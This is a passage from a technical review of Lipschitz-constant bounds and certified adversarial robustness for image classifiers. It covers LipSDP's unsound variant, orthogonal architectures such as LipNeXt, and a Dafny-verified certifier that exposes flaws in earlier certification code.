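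SeqLip reduced the bound for a ten-layer network with two inputs from 19,248 to 2,463, and the figure for AlexNet from 36 million to 5.5 million. However, an exhaustive search over patterns is feasible only up to about 20 units per layer. For larger layers, SeqLip uses a greedy search that may miss the worst pattern, so the result may be too small. The AlexNet calculation also used only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. The AlexNet figure is therefore not a proven upper bound, and neither is one from power iteration.

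### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse all the layers together, with a method called LipSDP. It relies on a single fact about the activation function. Compare two inputs to the network, and let $\Delta z$ be the resulting difference in the value that enters a ReLU unit and $\Delta h$ the difference in the value that leaves it. The slope $\Delta h / \Delta z$ is always between 0 and 1, so

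$$\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

Tanh and the sigmoid satisfy this too. Now let $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ be the differences in the network's input and output. LipSDP looks for the smallest number $\rho$, together with a non-negative multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each hidden unit, such that

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i 2\lambda_i\,\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i)$$

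for all values of $\Delta x$ and the $\Delta h_i$, including combinations that the network can never produce. In a real network the right-hand side is never negative, so the left-hand side isn't either, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a global Lipschitz constant. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition amounts to a certain matrix having no positive eigenvalues. Minimising $\rho$ under such a condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

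Recall the function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which has a product bound of 2 and a true constant of 1. With $\rho$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the difference between the two sides of the condition is a perfect square:

$$(\Delta x)^2 - (\Delta y)^2 = (\Delta x - \Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2 + 2\Delta h_1(\Delta x - \Delta h_1) + 2\Delta h_2(\Delta x - \Delta h_2).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side, with $\Delta y = \Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2$, confirms this. None of its three terms can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input does. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant. It also finds the true constant for the margin of the toy network with inputs $p$ and $q$, where multipliers of 12 and 24 give 6, compared with 10.3 from the best product method.

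LipSDP is not always exact. Like the product bound, it does not depend on the biases, so if we change the bias of −1 in $f$ to 0, LipSDP still gives 1, but the true constant becomes 0.

### The unsound variant of LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues describe three variants. LipSDP-Neuron is the one above, with a multiplier for each unit. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for each layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network has a multiplier for each unit and for every pair of units. The 2019 paper presents it as the most accurate, but this variant is not sound for ReLU networks.

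For each pair of units $i$ and $j$, LipSDP-Network assumes that

$$(\Delta h_i - \Delta h_j)\,\big((\Delta z_i - \Delta z_j) - (\Delta h_i - \Delta h_j)\big) \ge 0.$$

Suppose unit $i$'s input rises from 0 to 1, while unit $j$'s input rises from −2 to −1. Both inputs rise by 1, but only unit $i$'s output changes. The expression is then $1 \times (0 - 1) = -1$, which contradicts the assumption. The assumption fails because the slope limit applies to two points on the ReLU curve, while the changes in two units involve four.

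This flaw can make the bound meaningless. For $f$, LipSDP-Network can set the pair's multiplier to 1/2 and the others to zero, and the condition then holds for every positive $\rho$. The method would then give a Lipschitz bound arbitrarily close to zero, although $f$ rises from 0 to 1, and a certifier that relied on this bound could certify almost any radius. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the bounds from LipSDP-Network almost coincide with a lower bound on the true constant, but given the flaw, this is not evidence that the method is accurate.

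The argument is valid with one multiplier per unit or per layer, which makes the matrix of multipliers diagonal. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) states LipSDP in this form. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) cites the 2019 lemma for the set of allowed multipliers, and the original text of that lemma includes the pairwise terms. Saying "we used LipSDP" therefore does not establish soundness, and an assessor should ask which multipliers the software allowed.

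An SDP solver also returns only approximate numbers, so a proof needs a separate check that the matrix condition holds. This check is much easier than finding the multipliers, and if it is rigorous, nobody has to trust the solver.

### Making LipSDP faster

The main drawback of LipSDP is its running time, which grows much faster than the number of hidden units. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one with 3,000.

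For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of a few layers, bound each block and multiply the bounds. The result is sound, but each split reintroduces the looseness of the product bound. With five-layer blocks, they bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 hidden units in about 12 minutes, or 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer.

Other methods use the fact that most of the large matrix in the condition is zero, because each layer's variables interact only with those of the neighbouring layers. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) replaces the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This loses no accuracy, and the speed advantage grows with depth. A more recent method, ECLipsE, solves one small SDP per layer. Its running time grows linearly with depth, and its memory use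 does not grow with depth, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as generally still much less scalable than the product bound.

### Local bounds from intervals

A local bound can use the biases, because they determine which units can switch on or off in the region. The simplest method propagates intervals through the network to compute a range for the value entering each unit. It then sorts the units into always on, always off and undecided. The slope of an undecided unit can be anything from 0 to 1. The method then works backwards from the output to compute a range for each partial derivative.

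For the toy network at $(0.6, 0.5)$ in the maximum norm, both hidden units stay on throughout the region of radius 0.05, so the margin's gradient is exactly $(0, -6)$ and the local constant is 6. Just below radius 0.1, the first unit stays on but the second may switch off. The margin's derivative then lies between 0 and 4 with respect to $p$, and between −6 and −2 with respect to $q$. Adding the largest absolute values of the two derivatives gives a constant of 10. The true local constant is still 6, because the derivatives cannot reach both extremes at once, and even the true global constant is 8. Since the margin is 1, this method certifies every radius below 0.1, compared with a true limit of 0.167. Computing intervals for the hidden values alone, without slopes, certifies only radii below 0.071.

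Dual numbers give the same kind of bound in a single forward pass. A dual number carries a value and a derivative, and the rules of arithmetic update both at once. If both parts are intervals, the pass ends with a range for the output and a range for its derivative. A ReLU that is always on leaves the derivative's interval unchanged, one that is always off sets it to zero, and an undecided one widens it to include zero. But each input coordinate needs its own derivative, and an image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

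Local information can also tighten the bound from an SDP. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) allows each unit its own range of slopes, so the SDP no longer treats a unit that is always on in the region as possibly off. Its results are proven upper bounds, and in the experiments they approached the norm of the Jacobian at the input as the region shrank. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (Ebihara, Dai and colleagues, 2023) adds a test that can show when the bound from its SDP is exact. Ebihara and colleagues report that their SDPs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

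### The exact constant of a small network

Computing the exact constant of even a small network shows how loose other methods' bounds are. LipMIP, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis, gives each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 for off or 1 for on. It encodes the network and its gradient as linear constraints, then uses a mixed-integer solver to find the largest gradient norm in the region. The solver may need exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives a faster but looser method, LipLP. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) takes a related approach, using quadratic constraints to derive lower and upper bounds and conditions under which they equal the exact constant.

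Jordan and Dimakis compared eight methods on two kinds of small network. For networks with 60 hidden units that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, they bounded the Lipschitz constant over a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.1. For networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden units, they bounded it over the whole unit cube. FastLip, an interval method, overestimated the constant by 63% on the digits and by 388% on the cube, where far more units can switch. LipSDP overestimated it by 114% on the digits and 39% on the cube. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LipSDP, which computes a global constant in the Euclidean norm, but it still suggests using intervals for small regions and an SDP for large ones.

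CLEVER estimates the constant from sampled gradients, and its estimate was 37% too low on the digits. A certifier that used this estimate would produce radii 59% larger than the exact constant supports.

In the table of results, "sound" means sound in exact arithmetic. Where two percentages appear, they show how much the bound exceeds the exact local constant on the digits and on the cube, respectively.

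| Method | Sound? | Tightness | Cost and largest network reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of closed-form norms | Yes | $10^4$ to $10^{10}$ times the product of true norms | One pass over the weights; 12 hidden layers |
| Product, power iteration | No | Approaches the product bound from below | 3.0 s for ResNet152 |
| Product, Gram iteration | Yes, but convolutions need circular padding | Approaches the product bound from above | 0.26 s for ResNet152 |
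| Greedy SeqLip | No | About 1/7 of the product bound on AlexNet | 0.02 s for 60 units; AlexNet |
| LipSDP-Neuron | Yes | 114%, 39% | 12 minutes for 50,000 units in blocks |
| Chordal-LipSDP | Yes | Same as LipSDP | Several smaller constraints; gains most on deep networks |
| ECLipsE | Yes | Global bound | One small SDP per layer; memory independent of depth |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Yes | Near-exact on very small regions | A new computation for each region |
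| FastLip (intervals) | Yes | 63%, 388% | 0.002 s for 60 units |
| LipLP | Yes | 39%, 362% | 0.2 s for 60 units |
| LipMIP | Yes | Exact | 69 s for 60 units; exponential at worst |

A network in an aircraft has fixed weights, so its developers need to compute a global constant only once and can spend hours doing it. LipMIP takes 69 seconds per region even for a tiny network, which is too slow to run on every camera image. Murray uses the product bound with Gram iteration, as do Tobler and colleagues, on networks whose training kept the bound small.

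## Networks trained or built to have a small constant

For an ordinarily trained network, the product bound is usually far too large to certify anything. Leino and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the usual way and obtained a global bound of about 12 million. Certifying an image at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a standard choice for this dataset, would require a margin above 1.7 million. The network classified 85.7% of the test images correctly, but its verified robust accuracy was 0.0%. This radius is small. It allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 grey levels, or 1,296 of the image's 3,072 colour values to change by one grey level each.

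Both the bound and the network contribute to this failure. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network still classified 96.9% of the test images correctly when an optimiser attacked it, but the product bound certified none of them, so the problem there was the bound. On CIFAR-10, the attack left only 31.9% of the images correctly classified, so even a perfect certifier could not have certified more than that.

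Ordinary training does not discourage a layer from stretching directions that the training images rarely use, but the product bound counts these directions in full. For another ordinary MNIST network, the global bound was 54,000, while the steepest slope Leino and colleagues could find anywhere was about 140. For a network they trained to have a small bound, the bound was 2.3 and the steepest slope they found was 1.9.

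### Training with a "not robust" class

Leino and colleagues achieve this by including the extra output, with which the network abstains, in the training. It stands for "not robust", and ordinary training software can optimise it like any other output. If the network chooses class $j$, and $y_i$ is the score of class $i$, the extra output has the score

$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\big(y_i + L_{i,j}\,\varepsilon\big),$$

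where $L_{i,j}$ is the margin Lipschitz constant. Each competitor's score is raised by the most that its margin could shrink within the ball. The chosen class beats the extra output exactly when it passes the margin check against every competitor.

In the earlier example, the scores are 4, 1 and 0 and the margin constants are 6 and 10. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the extra score is the larger of $1 + 1.8$ and $0 + 3$, which is 3. The chosen class's score of 4 exceeds this, so the prediction is certified. At $\varepsilon = 0.45$, the extra score rises to 4.5, which exceeds 4, so the network outputs "not robust".

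In training, "not robust" is a class that is never the right answer. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and training minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with the first class correct, that probability would be 0.94 without the extra output, for a loss of 0.07. The extra output lowers the probability to 0.70 and raises the loss to 0.36. The extra score depends on the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so training can reduce the loss by shrinking these norms as well as by widening the margin. Halving both constants while keeping the class scores the same would reduce the loss to 0.17.

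Leino and colleagues obtained better results with a loss in two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss without the extra output} + \lambda \cdot D.$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the extra output changes the network's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. For one MNIST network, $\lambda$ was raised from 0.1 to 2 during training.

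Computing the norms afresh at every update would be slow, so they ran a few rounds of power iteration each time, starting from the vector left by the previous update. This can underestimate the norms, which does no harm during training as long as the final certificates use a true upper bound. Their final certificates also relied on power iteration, however, run until it converged, so the published accuracies are strictly estimates. (Tobler and colleagues found further flaws in the published certifier.)

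| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training: accuracy | Robust training: accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

The last three columns describe the robustly trained networks. Ordinarily trained networks had a verified robust accuracy of 0.0% in every row. As *LiST* (2026) points out, the true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, because a certifier can fail to certify robust images and an attack can fail to find adversarial examples. For the CIFAR-10 network, that range is 58.4% to 69.2%.

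Tsuzuku and colleagues had already trained networks against a global bound in 2018, by adding $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon L$ to the score of every wrong class. Their method reached only 38.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Leino and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the method penalises the network even for classes whose boundaries are far from the image, whereas their "not robust" score depends only on the closest competing class.

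### Fixing the constant by construction

A designer can build a network whose constant cannot exceed 1, instead of penalising a large constant. If no layer stretches any vector, the product bound is at most 1 whatever the training data. Fixing the constant at 1 loses no generality, since multiplying the output by $K$ turns a network with constant 1 into one with constant $K$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of such designs.

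The method that requires the least computation is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. This limits the largest singular value to 1, but the others can be much smaller. A difference between two inputs can then shrink at every layer until little of it reaches the output, so margins become small while the computed constant stays at 1.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, argue that the layers should instead preserve the length of the gradient. For a square weight matrix, this means making it orthogonal, so that every singular value is 1 and the matrix only rotates or reflects. They prove that if a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 computes a function with a slope of 1 almost everywhere, matrices whose singular values all equal 1 can replace its weights without changing the function.

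To obtain such matrices, they use a procedure by Björck and Bowie. In its simplest form, each step replaces the matrix $A$ with

$$A\,\big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - A^\top A)\big).$$

This changes each singular value $s$ to $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Anil and colleagues run two or three steps at each pass during training and 15 or more at the end. In exact arithmetic, if the starting values are below $\sqrt{3}$, no later value exceeds 1, so a layer stopped early may shrink vectors slightly but never stretches them.

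### Why ReLU is a poor fit

Orthogonal weights do not preserve the gradient's norm if the activation function shrinks it. A ReLU that is off multiplies its part of the gradient by zero, and no later layer can restore what was lost if its weight matrix has a norm of at most 1. The network can keep a slope of 1 everywhere only if every ReLU that affects the output stays on, which makes the network a linear function. Anil and colleagues prove this for any activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases as its input increases and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including tanh and the sigmoid.

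The absolute value function shows the loss. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The hidden layer multiplies $x$ by the column $(1, -1)$ and the output layer multiplies the result by the row $(1, 1)$. Each matrix has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling both down to a norm of 1 gives $|x|/2$, which has half the slope. A classifier built this way would have half the margin, and therefore half the certified radius.

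Anil and colleagues use the GroupSort activation, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it outputs the larger value and then the smaller, and is known as MaxMin or MinMax. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. A network with GroupSort can also compute the absolute value while keeping the product bound tight. Multiplying $x$ by $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the pair $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$. Sorting gives $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying by the row $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $|x|$. Both matrices have norm 1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true constant.

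Anil and colleagues tested the activations on cone-shaped functions with slope 1 in 128 to 512 dimensions, scoring a perfect fit as 1. Three-layer ReLU networks scored about 0.5, MaxMin networks between 0.72 and 0.87, and networks that sorted a whole layer at once 1.00. Certification also improved when Leino and colleagues replaced ReLU with MinMax. Verified robust accuracy rose from 51.0% to 58.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 51.9% to 62.8% on MNIST at the larger radius.

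Anil and colleagues prove that sorting networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed and bounded region. Their proof limits the weights in the maximum norm, and they left open whether the result also holds for spectral norms, which most certifiers use. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a universal approximation result for a family of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input.

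### LipNeXt

Until recently, networks of this kind were small, and they performed poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach up to about two billion parameters. Their network is a stack of identical blocks. Each block holds a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (channels) at each position, and does the following:

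1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some channels by one position across the grid, and multiplies by $R^\top$.
3. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix $M$ and adds a bias.
4. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest alone.

After the last block, the network replaces each channel with its Euclidean length over all positions, and a final layer computes the class scores. None of the steps before the scores can increase a distance.

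The shift in the second step replaces convolution. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with circular padding preserves all distances only if its grid of weights has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and may flip its sign. They therefore shift one sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions, which needs no weights. Without the shifts, no information passes between positions inside the blocks, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

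The absolute value in the fourth step is closely related to MinMax. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees gives their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the larger and smaller of the original values, which is the output of MinMax.

Earlier designs recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every step, which took a lot of computation for large matrices. LipNeXt instead updates the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by $\exp(A)$, where $A$ has small entries and $A^\top = -A$. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too. Since the entries of $A$ are small, the first few terms of the series $I + A + A^2/2 + \dots$ approximate $\exp(A)$ accurately enough. The small errors build up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix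 with the nearest orthogonal one.

The stored matrices are still approximately, not exactly, orthogonal. A network with 32 blocks applies 96 of them, and if each stretched some vector by 0.1%, the product bound would be 10% above 1. A rigorous certificate would therefore need a sound bound on the norm of each stored matrix, for example from Gram iteration, rather than an assumption that the norm is 1.

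In the table below, each pair of percentages gives accuracy on unaltered images, then verified robust accuracy. "Generated" means training also used artificial images from a diffusion model. BRONet (2025) was the strongest earlier network in most of these comparisons. LiResNet (2023) is the only earlier network that Hu and colleagues list for ImageNet at radius 1.

| Dataset | Radius | LipNeXt | Earlier network |
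|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0 / 73.2 (256M parameters) | BRONet: 81.6 / 70.6 (68M) |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 36/255 | 92.7 / 81.7 (512M) | BRONet: 87.2 / 78.3 (68M) |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4 / 44.1 (256M) | BRONet: 54.3 / 40.2 (68M) |
| CIFAR-100, generated | 36/255 | 63.6 / 55.2 (512M) | BRONet: 61.6 / 49.1 (68M) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5 / 35.0 (256M) | BRONet: 41.2 / 29.0 (75M) |
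| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 / 41.2 (2B) | BRONet: 49.3 / 37.6 (86M) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 / 22.4 (2B) | LiResNet: 18.8 / 14.2 (51M) |

Differences in network size and training data make some of these leads less impressive. When trained with generated images, BRONet reached 40.7% on ImageNet at radius 36/255, 0.5 points below a LipNeXt network that had more than 20 times as many parameters but used no generated images. The eight-point lead at radius 1 is over a network about 40 times smaller. Size does not explain everything, though, since a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt, slightly smaller than BRONet, still reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10 and 32.0% on Tiny-ImageNet.

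LipNeXt does not have the highest verified robust accuracy at every radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, the 256-million-parameter network reaches 43.3%. AOL, a 2022 design with nearly orthogonal layers, reached 49.0%, but it classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly.

### Must a small constant cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that accuracy and robustness can conflict unavoidably, and prove it for a simple artificial task. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version of the task with concrete numbers. Every input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each equal to the class times $10/\sqrt{d}$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

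Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.01, and a classifier that uses the average is almost never wrong. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can turn the weak features of one class into those of the other. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still 90% accurate under this attack.

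Every classifier faces this conflict. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. To reach 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs, a classifier must get at least 90% of those with a wrong strong feature right, which means getting the matching attacked inputs wrong. Its accuracy under attack therefore works out to at most 9%.

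The argument holds only if the two classes overlap. It also depends on the norm, because the attacker moves all the features at once. In Euclidean distance, a typical input is about 10 from the boundary of the averaging classifier but only 1 from the boundary of the classifier that uses the strong feature. By that measure, the averaging classifier, which is more accurate, is also more robust, so accuracy would not conflict with a Euclidean certificate in this example.

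*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) makes the opposing case for classes that do not overlap. If all possible inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust at every radius below $r$. The classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest possible input, which puts the boundary halfway between the classes. Leino and colleagues' argument for global constants also uses a halfway boundary, but it covers only a finite set of inputs instead of every input that can occur.

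The two results are compatible, because the artificial task has unbounded random noise, which makes its classes overlap. Which result matters in practice depends on the data. For photographs at a radius of 36/255, the reply seems much more plausible, since a person would not notice the change and the correct label would stay the same. A task with noisy sensor readings could be different. Even with well-separated classes, constructing the classifier in the proof requires knowing every possible input, while training uses only a limited number of examples.

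### The measured gap

The largest LipNeXt network classifies 57.0% of ImageNet test images correctly but has a verified robust accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, a gap of 15.8 points. At radius 1, the gap is 18.6 points. The best CIFAR-10 network has a gap of 11 points.

These gaps leave out the loss of ordinary accuracy. The best unconstrained classifiers reach about 90% on ImageNet, although they often use far more training data. LipNeXt includes a cleaner comparison between models of the same size, in which training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 57.0% to 41.0%. Current methods have this trade-off, though it may be avoidable in principle.

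Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 77.0% of the images correctly and certified 58.4%. For 7.8 points of the 18.6-point gap, the attack found an adversarial example, so those images cannot have a certificate. The other 10.8 points are undecided. The steepest slope the researchers found was 11.0, compared with a bound of 15.8, and using 11.0 in the margin check would have raised verified robust accuracy to about 64%. Since the true constant is at least 11.0, knowing it exactly would gain at most about 6 points. The remaining undecided images must either have gentler slopes near them than the network has elsewhere, or have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

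Training data and network size also limit verified robust accuracy. Adding generated images to the training data raised the verified robust accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2%, without changing its architecture. Without those images, enlarging the network improved ordinary accuracy but eventually reduced verified robust accuracy, a form of overfitting. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1, widening a 32-block network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised verified robust accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each increase in width helped. Adding depth helped much less, and going from 64 to 128 blocks changed verified robust accuracy from 26.9% to 26.8%.

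## Proving the certifier's own code

The theorem behind a robustness certificate covers the program that issues it only if the code does what the theorem assumes. The margin certificate requires a valid margin constant and the network's true margin. If the code computes either one wrongly, it can issue false certificates even though the theorem is true. As far as Tobler and colleagues knew in 2025, nobody had proved the code of such a certifier correct.

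A machine-checked proof covers the code itself. The programmer states in logic what must be true when the program finishes, and a separate program, the verifier, accepts the code only if it can prove this for every possible input. The proof fails if the code has a mistake or the argument has a gap, either of which a human reader could easily miss.

### Three flaws in a published certifier

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the certifier that Leino and colleagues published. Two are programming errors and the third comes from floating-point arithmetic. All three can produce false certificates, although the theorem about margins is correct.

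One programming error is in the power iteration's rescaling step, which divides the vector by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the code first added $10^{-9}$ to the length. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but a layer with small weights produces very short ones. If a layer has the single weight $10^{-5}$, one round turns a vector of length 1 into one of length $10^{-10}$. Dividing by $10^{-10} + 10^{-9}$ then gives a length of 0.09 instead of 1, and the vector keeps shrinking in later rounds. The code estimated this layer's norm as $9.4 \times 10^{-6}$, about 6% too low.

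An attacker can make the error much larger. Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the product of the two norms unchanged. But after enough repetitions, the first layer's weights are so small that the code badly underestimates its norm, and therefore the product. Tobler and colleagues did this to the last two layers of an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. At ε = 1.58, the certifier reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42%, so it certified nearly every image that the network classified correctly. The network that Leino and colleagues trained to be robust at this radius reached 62.8%. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within the radius for 8,682 of the test images certified for their altered network. Someone could publish such an altered network as accurate and robust, and anyone who checked it with this certifier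 would wrongly confirm the claim.

The other programming error occurs when scores are equal. The "not robust" output should take the highest of the competitors' raised scores, so the code has to exclude the chosen class, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the highest score. If all the scores are equal, no competitor remains, the "not robust" score becomes minus infinity, and the certifier certifies the input at every radius. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and the scores $0.9x$ and $-0.9x$. At $x = 0$ both scores are 0, and any move below 0 changes the decision. The "not robust" score should be $1.8\varepsilon$, which would block the certificate.

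An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes all the scores zero. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that this works on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. Their networks have no biases, so an all-black image makes every score exactly zero and should work too.

The third flaw appears when weights are close to the smallest numbers the floating-point format can hold. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ and $-1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. The true margin constant is the difference between them, about $2.4 \times 10^{-38}$, but the certifier computed 0. Computing a norm normally involves squaring the weights, and a 32-bit format rounds squares this small to zero. With a constant of 0, the certifier certified every output at every radius.

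### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each routine, the programmer states what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. Dafny uses an automatic theorem prover to check that the code meets these conditions and reports an error wherever the proof fails.

The Dafny code defines a network $N$ as a list of matrices with ReLU between them. The predicate $\mathrm{Robust}(v, s, \varepsilon, N)$ is the usual definition of robustness for an input $v$ with scores $s = N(v)$.

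The routine that issues certificates receives the scores $s$, the radius $\varepsilon$ and a table $L$ of margin constants. Dafny proves that if the routine returns "true", then

$$\forall v, N:\ \big(N(v) = s \ \text{ and } L \text{ is valid for } N\big) \implies \mathrm{Robust}(v, s, \varepsilon, N).$$

The routine does not use the image or the weights, so the certificate covers every input that produces these scores. The proof applies only when the certifier answers "true", so experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

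### How the program works

The first stage runs once per network. It uses Gram iteration to compute an upper bound on the spectral norm of every matrix except the last. Then, for each pair of classes, it bounds the length of the difference between the two output rows and multiplies that bound by the bounds for the earlier layers, one at a time, from back to front.

To prove this loop correct, Dafny needs a statement that is true before and after every step. Here the statement is that the current number is a valid margin constant for the layers processed so far, treated as a network of their own. Tobler and colleagues supplied lemmas showing that this is true for the last layer alone and remains true when the loop adds an earlier layer and multiplies by its norm. After the loop processes the first layer, the number is a valid constant for the whole network.

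The program computes in exact fractions, which rules out the floating-point flaw. But the square root of a fraction is often not a fraction, so the program computes an upper bound with Heron's method. To bound $\sqrt{x}$, it starts with a number $r$ that is at least $\sqrt{x}$ and repeatedly replaces it with $(r + x/r)/2$. For $x = 2$, this gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, while the true root is 1.41421. Every value is at least as large as the root, so the program can stop at any point.

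For the network with the tiny weights, the verified program computes a margin constant of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$. This result is sound, but it is about $10^{26}$ times too large because Heron's method starts at 1, roughly halves its estimate at each step and stops once the estimate changes by less than $10^{-11}$.

The second stage applies the margin check to each output. Equal scores give a margin of zero, so the program does not certify the output, even at a radius of zero. The check takes about 8 milliseconds per output, including reading and printing text, whatever the size of the network.

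### Results

Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with the method of Leino and colleagues and ran the certifier on a 2021 laptop.

| Dataset and radius | Hidden units | Accuracy | Certified | Verified robust accuracy | Time for the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1,024 in 8 layers | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 1,664 in 12 layers | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
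| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 1,536 in 8 layers | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

On these networks, the flawed certifier of Leino and colleagues certifies only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points more images than the verified program, so a comparison on ordinary networks would probably not have exposed the flaws. For MNIST, attacks show that at most about 97.5% of images are robust, less than two points above the share that the verified program certifies.

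The proof does not explain the poor CIFAR-10 result, because the unverified code reaches a verified robust accuracy only 0.22 points higher on the same network. The main limitation is that the Dafny certifier handles only dense layers (in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer) with ReLU and no biases. LipNeXt reaches 81.7% at the same radius with a very different architecture and generated training images, but its certification code has not been proved correct. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be straightforward to add and think convolutional layers may be possible.

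### What still has to be trusted

A machine-checked proof reduces what people have to trust, but it leaves several things:

- **The definitions and assumptions.** Someone has to read the Dafny definition of robustness and agree that it is the right one. Tobler and colleagues also assume some standard mathematics without proof, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two facts about matrix norms. If they had mistyped one of these, Dafny might accept a false proof.
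- **The Dafny tool chain.** An error in the verifier or its theorem prover could let a wrong program through. The compiler, the library for exact fractions and the computer also have to work correctly. Aviation guidance deals with trust in tools through tool qualification.
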